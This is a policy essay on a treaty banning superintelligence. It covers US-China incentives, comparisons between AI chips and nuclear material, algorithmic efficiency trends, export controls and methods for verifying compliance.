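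China's goal is harder to establish. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, thinks China is competing over a longer period than the United States. He says American officials and companies believe everything depends on who reaches superintelligence first. Beijing has put more effort into governing the use of AI at home. It has pressed employers to slow job losses, encouraged schools to teach students to use AI, and written rules that it offers to trading partners as a model. Abraham and colleagues likewise note evidence that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models and China on putting models to use. A plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 fits this description. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and sets no date for AGI.

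Chinese companies describe their goals differently from the government. DeepSeek's founder has called AGI his firm's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate aim. The government could also join a race for superintelligence without starting from scratch, because the chips, power plants and engineers that spread AI through an economy would also be useful in that race. The evidence suggests that China's leaders are not yet staking as much on superintelligence as Trump says he is, but it does not show that they would let the United States build it alone.

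If they do care less about the prize, they should lose little from a ban on superintelligence itself, but they may still not want to slow down for America's sake. Rapley expects Beijing to answer that if the Americans fear losing control of their systems, they are free to slow down themselves. That answer makes sense if the danger is only to whoever builds the machine, but much less if a catastrophe would reach China as well, as the example assumes. American scientists may have most to gain by persuading their Chinese counterparts that it would.

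### Whether a lead would be decisive

Nuclear rivals eventually had a reason to stop adding to their arsenals. Once both the United States and the Soviet Union could absorb an attack and still destroy the other, a thousand more warheads added little security, and each could give up building them without much loss. But policy was slow to change, and the world's stockpiles kept growing until the mid-1980s, some two decades after both countries had reached that position.

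Many people expect AI to differ from nuclear weapons because the first country to build a superintelligence might stay ahead for good. Recursive self-improvement might turn a lead of a few months into one of many years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the winner could become strong enough to disable a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. If so, the two countries would not be vulnerable to each other as nuclear powers are, and coming second would be a disaster. This is the best reason for a government that fears the technology to build it anyway.

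The political scientist James Fearon, in an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that any AI could overturn nuclear deterrence. He argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its few nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The owner of a superintelligence could safely conquer a nuclear power only by destroying all of that country's weapons in one strike or stopping nearly all of those it fired.

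A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same moment. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks and choose its movements at random, which no intelligence can predict without the necessary information. Missile defence is similarly difficult, and even a perfect shield against missiles would not stop a bomb smuggled in the way drugs are or released from a ship near a port.

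Fearon adds that even with a brilliant weapon design, people would still have to build factories, settle disputes over money and train forces, which would give a rival time to respond. Bauschard similarly argues that Amodei's essay treats the quality of models as decisive and neglects energy, minerals, logistics and alliances.

The early Cold War gives Fearon's view some support. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin or building its own bomb. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the United States had few bombs at first, and because an advanced AI might be able to design a better one, which a bomb cannot do.

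Fearon's argument is persuasive about invasion but less so about other ways of losing. A country could keep its missiles and still depend on a rival for medicines, software and most of its income. He concedes that an AI able to manipulate a country's leaders at will would defeat his argument, though he considers this fanciful. He also expects the lagging country to have time to disperse its weapons and secure its communications, but very fast progress would shorten that time. He offers no considered view on AI systems that pursue aims of their own, which many supporters of a ban fear most.

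His argument would matter to a treaty even if it were only partly right. If winning in the example were worth 50 instead of 100, and losing −25 instead of −50, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game once the risk passed 1/21, or about 4.8%. A 5% risk would then be enough, without any change in the technology or in anyone's honesty. Showing that a lead would bring less power than governments expect may therefore help a ban as much as showing that the danger is greater.

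Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain an unbeatable weapon will race as hard as one that is right, and may even consider a preemptive attack on the rival's laboratories.

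## AI chips compared with uranium and plutonium

Governments that fear each other's secret projects need evidence that none exist. Every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make, so arms control inspectors get much of this evidence by measuring uranium and plutonium.

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only about 1% heavier, so enrichment plants typically separate the two by spinning uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium barely occurs in nature, so a country has to make it by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Anyone who wants a bomb must build these facilities or take material from someone who has them, which keeps the number of places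 to watch manageable. The IAEA monitors just over 700 declared facilities.

### How inspectors count bomb material

The IAEA plans its work around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more). For less enriched uranium, which needs further processing, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235.

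The agency also estimates how long a cheater would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. It assumes the cheater has already built and tested everything else. Plutonium metal would take seven to ten days, plutonium in spent fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. These times determine how often inspectors need to visit. Inspectors traditionally aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

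Inspectors look for both a sudden removal of nuclear material and small thefts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. They must also watch for tricks, such as dummy fuel rods or material a plant has borrowed from another site for an inspection.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the agency's significant quantities should be about eight times lower, or about 1 kg for plutonium. If that is right, inspectors could miss the loss of several bombs' worth of material. But physics determines how much material a bomb of a given design needs, so the agency could correct the figures once and keep them.

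### Counting chips

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to bomb material, and they too come from a few facilities that are hard to replicate. Scher and colleagues describe the supply chain in their draft treaty. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the advanced processors inside them, mostly with a process that perhaps two or three of its plants can run. Two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these sites could record each new chip and follow it to its data centre. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, but it already accepts IAEA inspections of its nuclear sites without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement.

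Finding chips that already exist is harder, and how hard depends mostly on how many are in one place. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the substations, power lines and waste heat. Sixteen H100s are much harder to find because they draw only about 11 kilowatts, about as much as a powerful electric shower.

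The draft treaty sets its limit at sixteen H100 chips. Any larger group would have to be in a declared and monitored facility, although its owner could keep the chips and use them remotely. The drafters chose sixteen because of how long that many chips would take to reach the treaty's training thresholds. If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and a training run achieves 40% of that, sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations, where the draft begins to require approval, in about 18 days, and 10²⁴, where its ban begins, in about five years. The drafters' own figures are 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format in which the chip works twice as fast.

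| H100s in one place | Power for the chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilisation | When the drafters expect to have registered such sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 4 weeks | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 9½ months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kW | 5 years | Year 2 |

The treaty text gives governments 120 days to find every group of more than sixteen H100s and move it into a declared facility, but the appendix on methods expects the search for the smallest groups to last two years. The longer estimate is more believable. To find the chips, authorities would check sales records, interview technicians, run sting operations and pay owners who come forward. Governments would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until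 inspectors had certified their destruction, so that nobody could report a chip as scrap and then repair it.

A large data centre is much easier to find than a small store of plutonium, but its owner could break the rules much faster. Ten thousand H100s would pass the draft's limit in three days, less than half the time the IAEA estimates it takes to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts. Monthly visits would be far too rare, so the draft calls for continuous monitoring of how owners use their chips.

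The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium is an estimate of how much a bomb needs. Nobody knows how many chips a superintelligence would need, so the drafters chose a limit of sixteen, which is small enough to be probably harmless and large enough to exempt hobbyists.

### Civilian use, growing stocks and copied models

Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3–5%, which cannot make a bomb without further enrichment. A country can therefore keep its reactors while the IAEA treats highly enriched uranium as a warning sign. Inspectors can tell an AI chip from a phone chip by its large memory and specialised circuits, but the chips that companies use to answer customers' questions can also be used to train a forbidden model.

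A government that locked up its AI chips would shut down a large industry. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Destroying the chips and the factories would be safer, since a country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues prefer monitoring because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, but monitoring allows a much shorter breakout time, the time a violator needs to obtain the forbidden system.

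The stock of chips is also growing, because demand still exceeds supply. Each year of delay adds chips that inspectors would later have to find, and may give governments time to build secret facilities. But chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect, which is that they do not last as long. The main isotope in bomb plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while an AI chip is typically in use for only a few years. If inspectors controlled the factories, hidden stocks would gradually wear out or become obsolete. The draft would let its council limit yearly production, so that members could replace old chips without stockpiling enough for a sudden breakout.

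Model weights can be copied, unlike uranium or plutonium, and this difference has no offsetting advantage for verification. An inspector who seals a container of plutonium knows where that plutonium is, but sealing a computer that holds a model's weights doesn't reveal how many copies exist elsewhere. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each, and had released the weights of many of them for anyone to download. Training one of these models took far more computing than sixteen chips could supply in a reasonable time, but running it takes very little. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, fits on a single H100 chip.

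Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using openly released models, so their draft treaty tries to keep people from improving them much by limiting further training to 10²³ operations. Sixteen H100s would take about six months to reach that limit, so a patient owner could do a good deal of illegal retraining outside monitored sites. Every open release before a treaty therefore raises the level of AI ability that the treaty cannot remove.

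### A requirement that keeps falling

The most serious difference is that the amount of computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. If it falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today will take a hundredth of that, or 10²², in about 4.2 years. Sixteen H100s could then do in 18 days what takes them five years now. If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb fell at the same rate, the 8 kg in the IAEA's tables would drop to about 100 grams in four years.

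A violator with sixteen chips could match today's 10²⁴-operation model fastest by waiting about a year and a half for better methods and then training for 11 months, which would take about two and a half years in total. This assumes that methods keep improving and that the violator learns about the improvements. A treaty that restricted research would try to prevent both.

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of 231 models by the research organisation Epoch AI. It found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, which means the computing needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. The data ended in 2023 and covered only pre-training, so they missed the later gains from teaching models to reason. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also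 estimated a yearly gain of about threefold, based on the falling prices of open models after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. But prices reflect the cost of running a model, which need not fall at the same rate as the cost of training one.

Most newer estimates for training are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models of similar ability and found yearly reductions in training compute from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, though it calls this method unreliable. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. Ho's figure includes post-training, and he attributes much of the gain to better data.

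The highest prominent estimate comes from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how quickly the smallest training run that reached each of several ability levels had shrunk. The median was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that the results for separate levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, and that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. These are good reasons to distrust the 60-fold figure, but the same critic, taking the data at face value, forecast that the training run needed for one ability level would shrink roughly 13-fold over the following year, far more than threefold.

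The rate may also be slower for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the most important improvements, especially the switch to the Transformer design used by modern language models, help large runs much more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain. Ho used the paper's results to calculate a rate of about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ operations, close to the sizes in the draft treaty. That rate is a long extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations. The experiments also left out the gains from better data and post-training.

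| Yearly fall in computing needed | Basis | Time until 10²² does the work of 10²⁴ | Time until one H100 does the work of sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as Ho calculates it | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI, data to 2023 | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 2 years | 14 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 20 months | 1 year |
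| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 13 months | 8 months |

Threefold is therefore a cautious figure for how quickly others can match an existing model, and two years may be a better guess than four. Much of this catching up comes from distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. In an early case that Ho cites, a small model trained this way kept 97% of the larger model's performance using about 3% of the computing. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it spreads existing abilities but helps much less with building the first superintelligence. The high rates therefore matter most for keeping today's abilities away from new groups, and a slower rate may better indicate how soon a small secret project could go beyond those abilities.

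The treaty's agency could respond by lowering its limits. If methods improve threefold a year, it would have to cut the sixteen-chip limit to about five after one year and about one after two and a half to hold abilities constant. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual chips and eventually ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that inspectors could monitor those computers and think they should not. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that the drafters cite, the Transformer cut the computing needed about sevenfold. Another jump of that size would use up nearly two years of the treaty's safety margin with little warning. Chip limits can gain several years at the slower rates of improvement, but they can't support a decades-long ban unless something also slows the improvement in methods.

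### Computing at the time of use

A limit on the computing power used in training has another weakness, because developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computing power when the model runs. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and choose the best. This is called inference scaling, and it does not count towards a training limit. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that it might make a model trained below a legal limit as powerful as one trained above it.

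Leading developers have already moved some of their effort away from pre-training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that models trained to reason were as large an advance as the Transformer on some tests. It also reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A regulator who ranked models by training compute would therefore have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

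Many techniques for using extra computing reach a plateau, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its normal computing might be unable to use most of it. Researchers can raise the plateau, but that takes skilled work. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds wide agreement in the field that training limits are still useful for a first screening but are not enough on their own. Counting all the computing spent on running a model would not fix the limits, because a popular, harmless chatbot would soon exceed any total low enough to catch a dangerous project.

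A limit on the number of chips is more robust than a limit on training, because inference needs chips too. Someone with sixteen H100s could have a model think for a long time about a few problems but could not run thousands of copies at once. However, the draft would let members keep running existing models on a large scale in monitored data centres. The drafters argued in 2025 that those models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much, and conceded that controls on inference would otherwise have to be more intrusive. That argument now looks weaker, because AI companies report that their models speed up the companies' own research. Permitted chips could therefore run models that look for better training methods.

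*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models how far AI could progress with a fixed number of chips. In the model, progress can feed on itself only if two conditions hold. AI must take over research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work does not hold up progress, and the chips must yield more research as methods improve. The second condition requires that each doubling of all the research done so far at least double the amount of automated research the same chips can do. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 doublings, just above the one required, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

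In simulations that allow for such uncertainties, progress accelerates without any new chips or human researchers in 49% of cases. The share ranges from zero when efficiency improves most slowly to 85% when it improves fastest, so the result depends heavily on the disputed threefold figure. The model also leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments and for training new systems. An inspected data centre would be short of this computing, which could slow progress. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to assume that freezing the number of chips would stop AI from advancing.

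### What export controls have achieved

American export controls are the largest attempt so far to keep AI chips from a rival. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and it has rewritten the rules several times. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the first version relied too heavily on the speed of the connections between chips. Manufacturers could understate that speed or sell chips whose speed buyers could change later. American officials also underestimated how much developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with connections slowed to comply with the rule.

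Buyers also used intermediaries. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. This is the best estimate available, and its tenfold uncertainty is as troubling as the number of chips. By comparison, the IAEA tries to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium.

A company can rent AI chips over the internet instead of smuggling them. This has no real nuclear equivalent, because a country cannot make a bomb from plutonium that stays in someone else's vault. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the Chinese company iFlyTek rented Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. For nearly twenty years, American officials had not treated the supply of cloud computing as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce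 Department power over remote use. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

The administration issued its own rule in November. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Because officials fear that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia,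 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand will pass chips on, the rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to those countries, except to American-owned customers.

"Significant" means more than the computing power of about 760 H100s at one data centre or a group of linked ones. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs had probably passed that level by 2025. The threshold is therefore a real obstacle to frontier training. But the same chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 38 days, so the rule would do little to enforce a ban as strict as the draft treaty's, whose limit for unmonitored chips is nearly 50 times lower. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, so the main effects will not appear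 before 2027.

American policy also weakens its own export controls. The government has allowed sales to China of the H200, a more capable successor to the H100, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that these sales help China develop better frontier models. The November rule formally removed the Biden administration's export category for model weights. Weights are the easiest part of an AI system to move, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish theirs for anyone to download, so chip controls cannot stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it.

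China has meanwhile learned to make more of its own chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although the controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometres. China still produces only about 4% as much AI computing power as the United States, by the estimate Mahmood reports. The controls have probably kept China's total AI computing power well below what it would otherwise have been, but Chinese companies have still trained models that come within about a year of the American ones.

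A treaty would have one advantage over export controls, because the Chinese government would help count the chips. It could search company records, question smugglers and order owners to register their chips, none of which American officials can do inside China. The search would still have to be very thorough. If smugglers had brought in a million H100s and the authorities found 99% of them, the remaining 10,000 could together perform 10²⁴ operations in three days. Foreign intelligence services could probably find a single site of that size, so a careful violator would spread the chips among a hundred small sites, even though training a model across them would be slower.

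## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Inspectors can count chips to learn who could build a forbidden AI, but the count doesn't show who is building one. A government that signed a ban would want to know how its rivals were using their chips while revealing as little as possible about its own use.

Arms control specialists call checking compliance "verification". Mittelsteadt (2021) notes in *AI Verification* that UN bodies define it as collecting and analysing information "in order to make a judgement as to whether a party is complying". It usually has four steps. Governments declare what they have and where it is. Other governments or an agency monitor them from a distance with satellites, sensors and cameras. Inspectors visit sites to confirm the declarations or follow up a suspicion. Officials then judge whether the evidence amounts to a violation.

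A declaration is of little use without the other steps. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its science advisers, warns that developers' reports on their own systems cannot replace outside checks. Inspections can also fail if they check only what a state has declared, as happened in Iraq. Baker describes how governments responded with Additional Protocols, agreements under which states declare more sites and inspectors can investigate suspect places with much less political difficulty. National intelligence agencies help by passing tips to inspectors.

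No inspection system catches every violation. Paul Nitze, a senior American defence official and arms negotiator, thought verification was good enough if it detected any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Under an AI treaty there would be little time to do this, because 10,000 H100 chips could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in three days.

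### What the superpowers let each other see

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some tremors, and they might have used the visits to spy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

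Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not findings from seismology. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, he describes how the two sides of the American debate used the same uncertain science. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that a cheater would find this easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. The negotiators also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

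Scientists then spent two decades reducing the doubt. From 1976, a Group of Scientific Experts from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries met in Geneva to design a worldwide system for detecting tests, and tried it out in large exercises in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When governments negotiated the 1996 test ban, they could adopt methods their own experts had tried together. American and Soviet teams also measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988. The 1974 limit on underground tests took effect in 1990, after the two governments agreed on better ways to check it.

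Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty Americans lived for thirteen years beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* The Americans had to make sure that no truck carried an SS-20, which the treaty banned. This took care because the Soviet Union could still build the SS-25, a long-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. The inspectors examined what came out of the factory but did not tour its production lines, so they could check compliance while the factory kept most of its methods secret.

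Inspectors can monitor missiles by watching a site's gate, because missiles are too big to smuggle out unseen. Model weights can leave a data centre through a cable, so inspectors at an AI site would have to check the work inside, where the secrets are kept.

### Transparency against security

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists whose work Daley summarises, use this problem to explain why arms control is rare. Each side needs enough access to see that the other is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a crisis or war. If one government needs to see more than the other can safely show, they cannot agree, even if both would prefer mutual restraint.

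Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have identified two features of a technology that affect how hard it is to check compliance without exposing secrets: whether an observer can tell forbidden uses from permitted ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian industry. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is common in industry, they see more that is unrelated to the treaty.

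| Technology | Telling forbidden from permitted uses | Place in civilian industry |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Fairly easy, even from a satellite | Almost none |
| Biotechnology | Hard, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons | Very large |
| AI data centres | Easy to recognise if large, but the work inside is invisible | Large and growing |

Silos therefore suited treaties that relied on satellites. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, partly for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give and partly because governments quarrelled over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. Daley places AI data centres between these two cases. A large data centre needs a lot of power, cooling and networking, which outsiders can see, but the same machines may serve a company's customers, its researchers and the armed forces.

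Whether data centres are more like silos or fermenters also depends on what a treaty forbids. If it required them all to shut down, they would be much like silos, because a running one would be a violation whatever it was doing. If it allowed them to run models for customers but not train new ones, they would be more like fermenters, because inspectors would have to check what each one was doing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits existing models and some training, so its inspectors would have this harder job.

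### Comparing 31 agreements

If danger determined how closely states let each other inspect, a treaty on superintelligence would have the strictest inspections of all. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues tested the link between danger and inspection using 31 agreements from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament institute at Uppsala University in Sweden. They scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on six features: how many ways it provides to check compliance, how deep inspectors' access goes, how independent the inspectors are, whether inspections start automatically, whether it provides for satellites and other national intelligence tools, and how many stages of a weapon's life it covers. The number of methods and the depth of access counted most toward the score.

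Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones. START I scored highest, at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8, the 1987 missile treaty at 53.7 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran at 48.8. But there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8, and the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other, scored 36.5, above the average for high-risk agreements.

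Wan and colleagues conclude that politics mattered more than danger in these exceptions. They attribute the highest scores to symmetry, since the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks of each other. The Iran deal does not fit that explanation, because Iran accepted intrusive inspections in return for sanctions relief while the other parties accepted no such inspections. A large enough reward can apparently replace symmetry.

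The scores measure an agreement's provisions, and the weights are a matter of choice. A low score doesn't mean the agreement failed. The first limits on long-range missiles relied entirely on satellites and other intelligence for verification, and Baker reports that the two superpowers are widely thought to have mostly complied with their arms limitation treaties. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect states to accept reporting duties and inspections triggered by particular events more readily than deep access to models and training data. A ban that allowed some training would need at least some of that deeper access.

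Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the same database to study who does the inspecting, counting 99 verification methods in 33 treaties. In bilateral treaties, the two countries inspected each other 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time. All ten clauses that protect satellites and similar tools from interference were in bilateral treaties. The researchers recommend a new international body for AI, with continuous monitoring and on-site inspections as a backstop. They think a multilateral treaty should also protect national intelligence tools.

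Staffing an inspection agency would be difficult. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier models may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

### Finding the chips

Governments have to find the chips before they can check what the chips are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they focus more on monitoring known facilities than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power.

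A chip inventory shows who could train a large model and where. Sales records are a good start. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, although it has confirmed the locations of only about 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. Many of the missing chips may be in China. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 chips into the country in 2024 and 2025.

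An inventory also reveals a country's total computing power and the locations of its data centres, which an enemy could attack. Baker thinks governments could accept this, since nearly all have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Inspectors could check an inventory remotely by timing messages between a chip and a trusted computer at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within about 1,000 km. This reveals almost nothing except the chip's rough location. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the method as highly effective and think the American government could introduce it in about a year, but it provides little information about chips in transit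 or in a warehouse. They also give a high rating to an untried method in which inspectors ask owners at short notice to send back particular chips. Shipping documents are a much weaker check, because people can forge them.

The ratings concern export controls, where the main opponents are smugglers and front companies. A government that wanted to break a treaty could control the buildings, the networks and the local officials, so the same methods would probably work less well against it.

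Satellites can observe a country without its permission, and they reveal little that wasn't already visible from above. They can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 MW in total and usually has cooling towers or big chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. But one with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit inside a shipping container.

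Joshua Clymer, a researcher, built a program to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single small test with public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records have the same weakness. A steady load of 10 MW is conspicuous, but it might belong to a factory, a university campus or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. A load of 100 kW doesn't stand out, because millions of medium-sized businesses draw about as much. The records can also reveal when a country is running its computers hardest.

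The draft treaty's limit of sixteen undeclared H100s is about 600 times lower than the number satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even above 10,000 chips, inspectors could not rule out a site that a government was actively hiding, though concealing 100,000 would be difficult. For anything smaller, investigators would depend largely on sales records and what people tell them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the methods closest to ready for use, because they need no new technology. They cannot say how well these methods would work, since that depends on how many people take part in a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

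### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out whether each site's operator has described its work truthfully, and whether the chips are also doing work that the operator left out. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually do both for projects that use thousands of chips for months, by combining several independent methods so that the checks still work if one method fails. The main methods differ in what they reveal and how far engineers have developed them.

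| Method | What it shows | What it may give away | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present and working | Layout, equipment and military users | Established, but slow and costly |
| Usage records with sampled reruns | Whether declared work happened as described | Code, data and models, unless inspectors rerun the work securely | Pilot projects |
| Network taps | What data went in and out | The rhythm of research, and content if badly protected | Feasible at a site's edge, harder inside |
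| Power sensors | Whether chips depart from permitted work | When and how hard the chips work | Small laboratory trials |
| Attestation by the chip | Which software ran | Little, if the chip is trustworthy | On sale for cloud security, but not proof against governments |

Physical inspection is the most familiar method, but inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe the alleged deception, in which inspectors saw non-working replica servers with labels and serial numbers matching equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can guard against this by checking the identity of the people they meet and testing whether the machines run. But even a thorough visit reveals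 little about what the chips were doing before the inspectors arrived.

Usage records can cover the time between visits. The operator keeps a log of the models, code and data it used, and gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry. The fingerprint does not reveal the entry, but it would no longer match if the operator later altered the entry. Inspectors then pick some entries at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats the work. If the results match the log, those entries are probably true.

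Inspectors can rerun a small sample of the entries. If 1% of the entries are false, rerunning 300 chosen at random gives inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming that every false entry fails the test. Inspectors also have to confirm that the declared work accounts for nearly all of the site's capacity, or the operator could use the rest to train a forbidden model without logging it.

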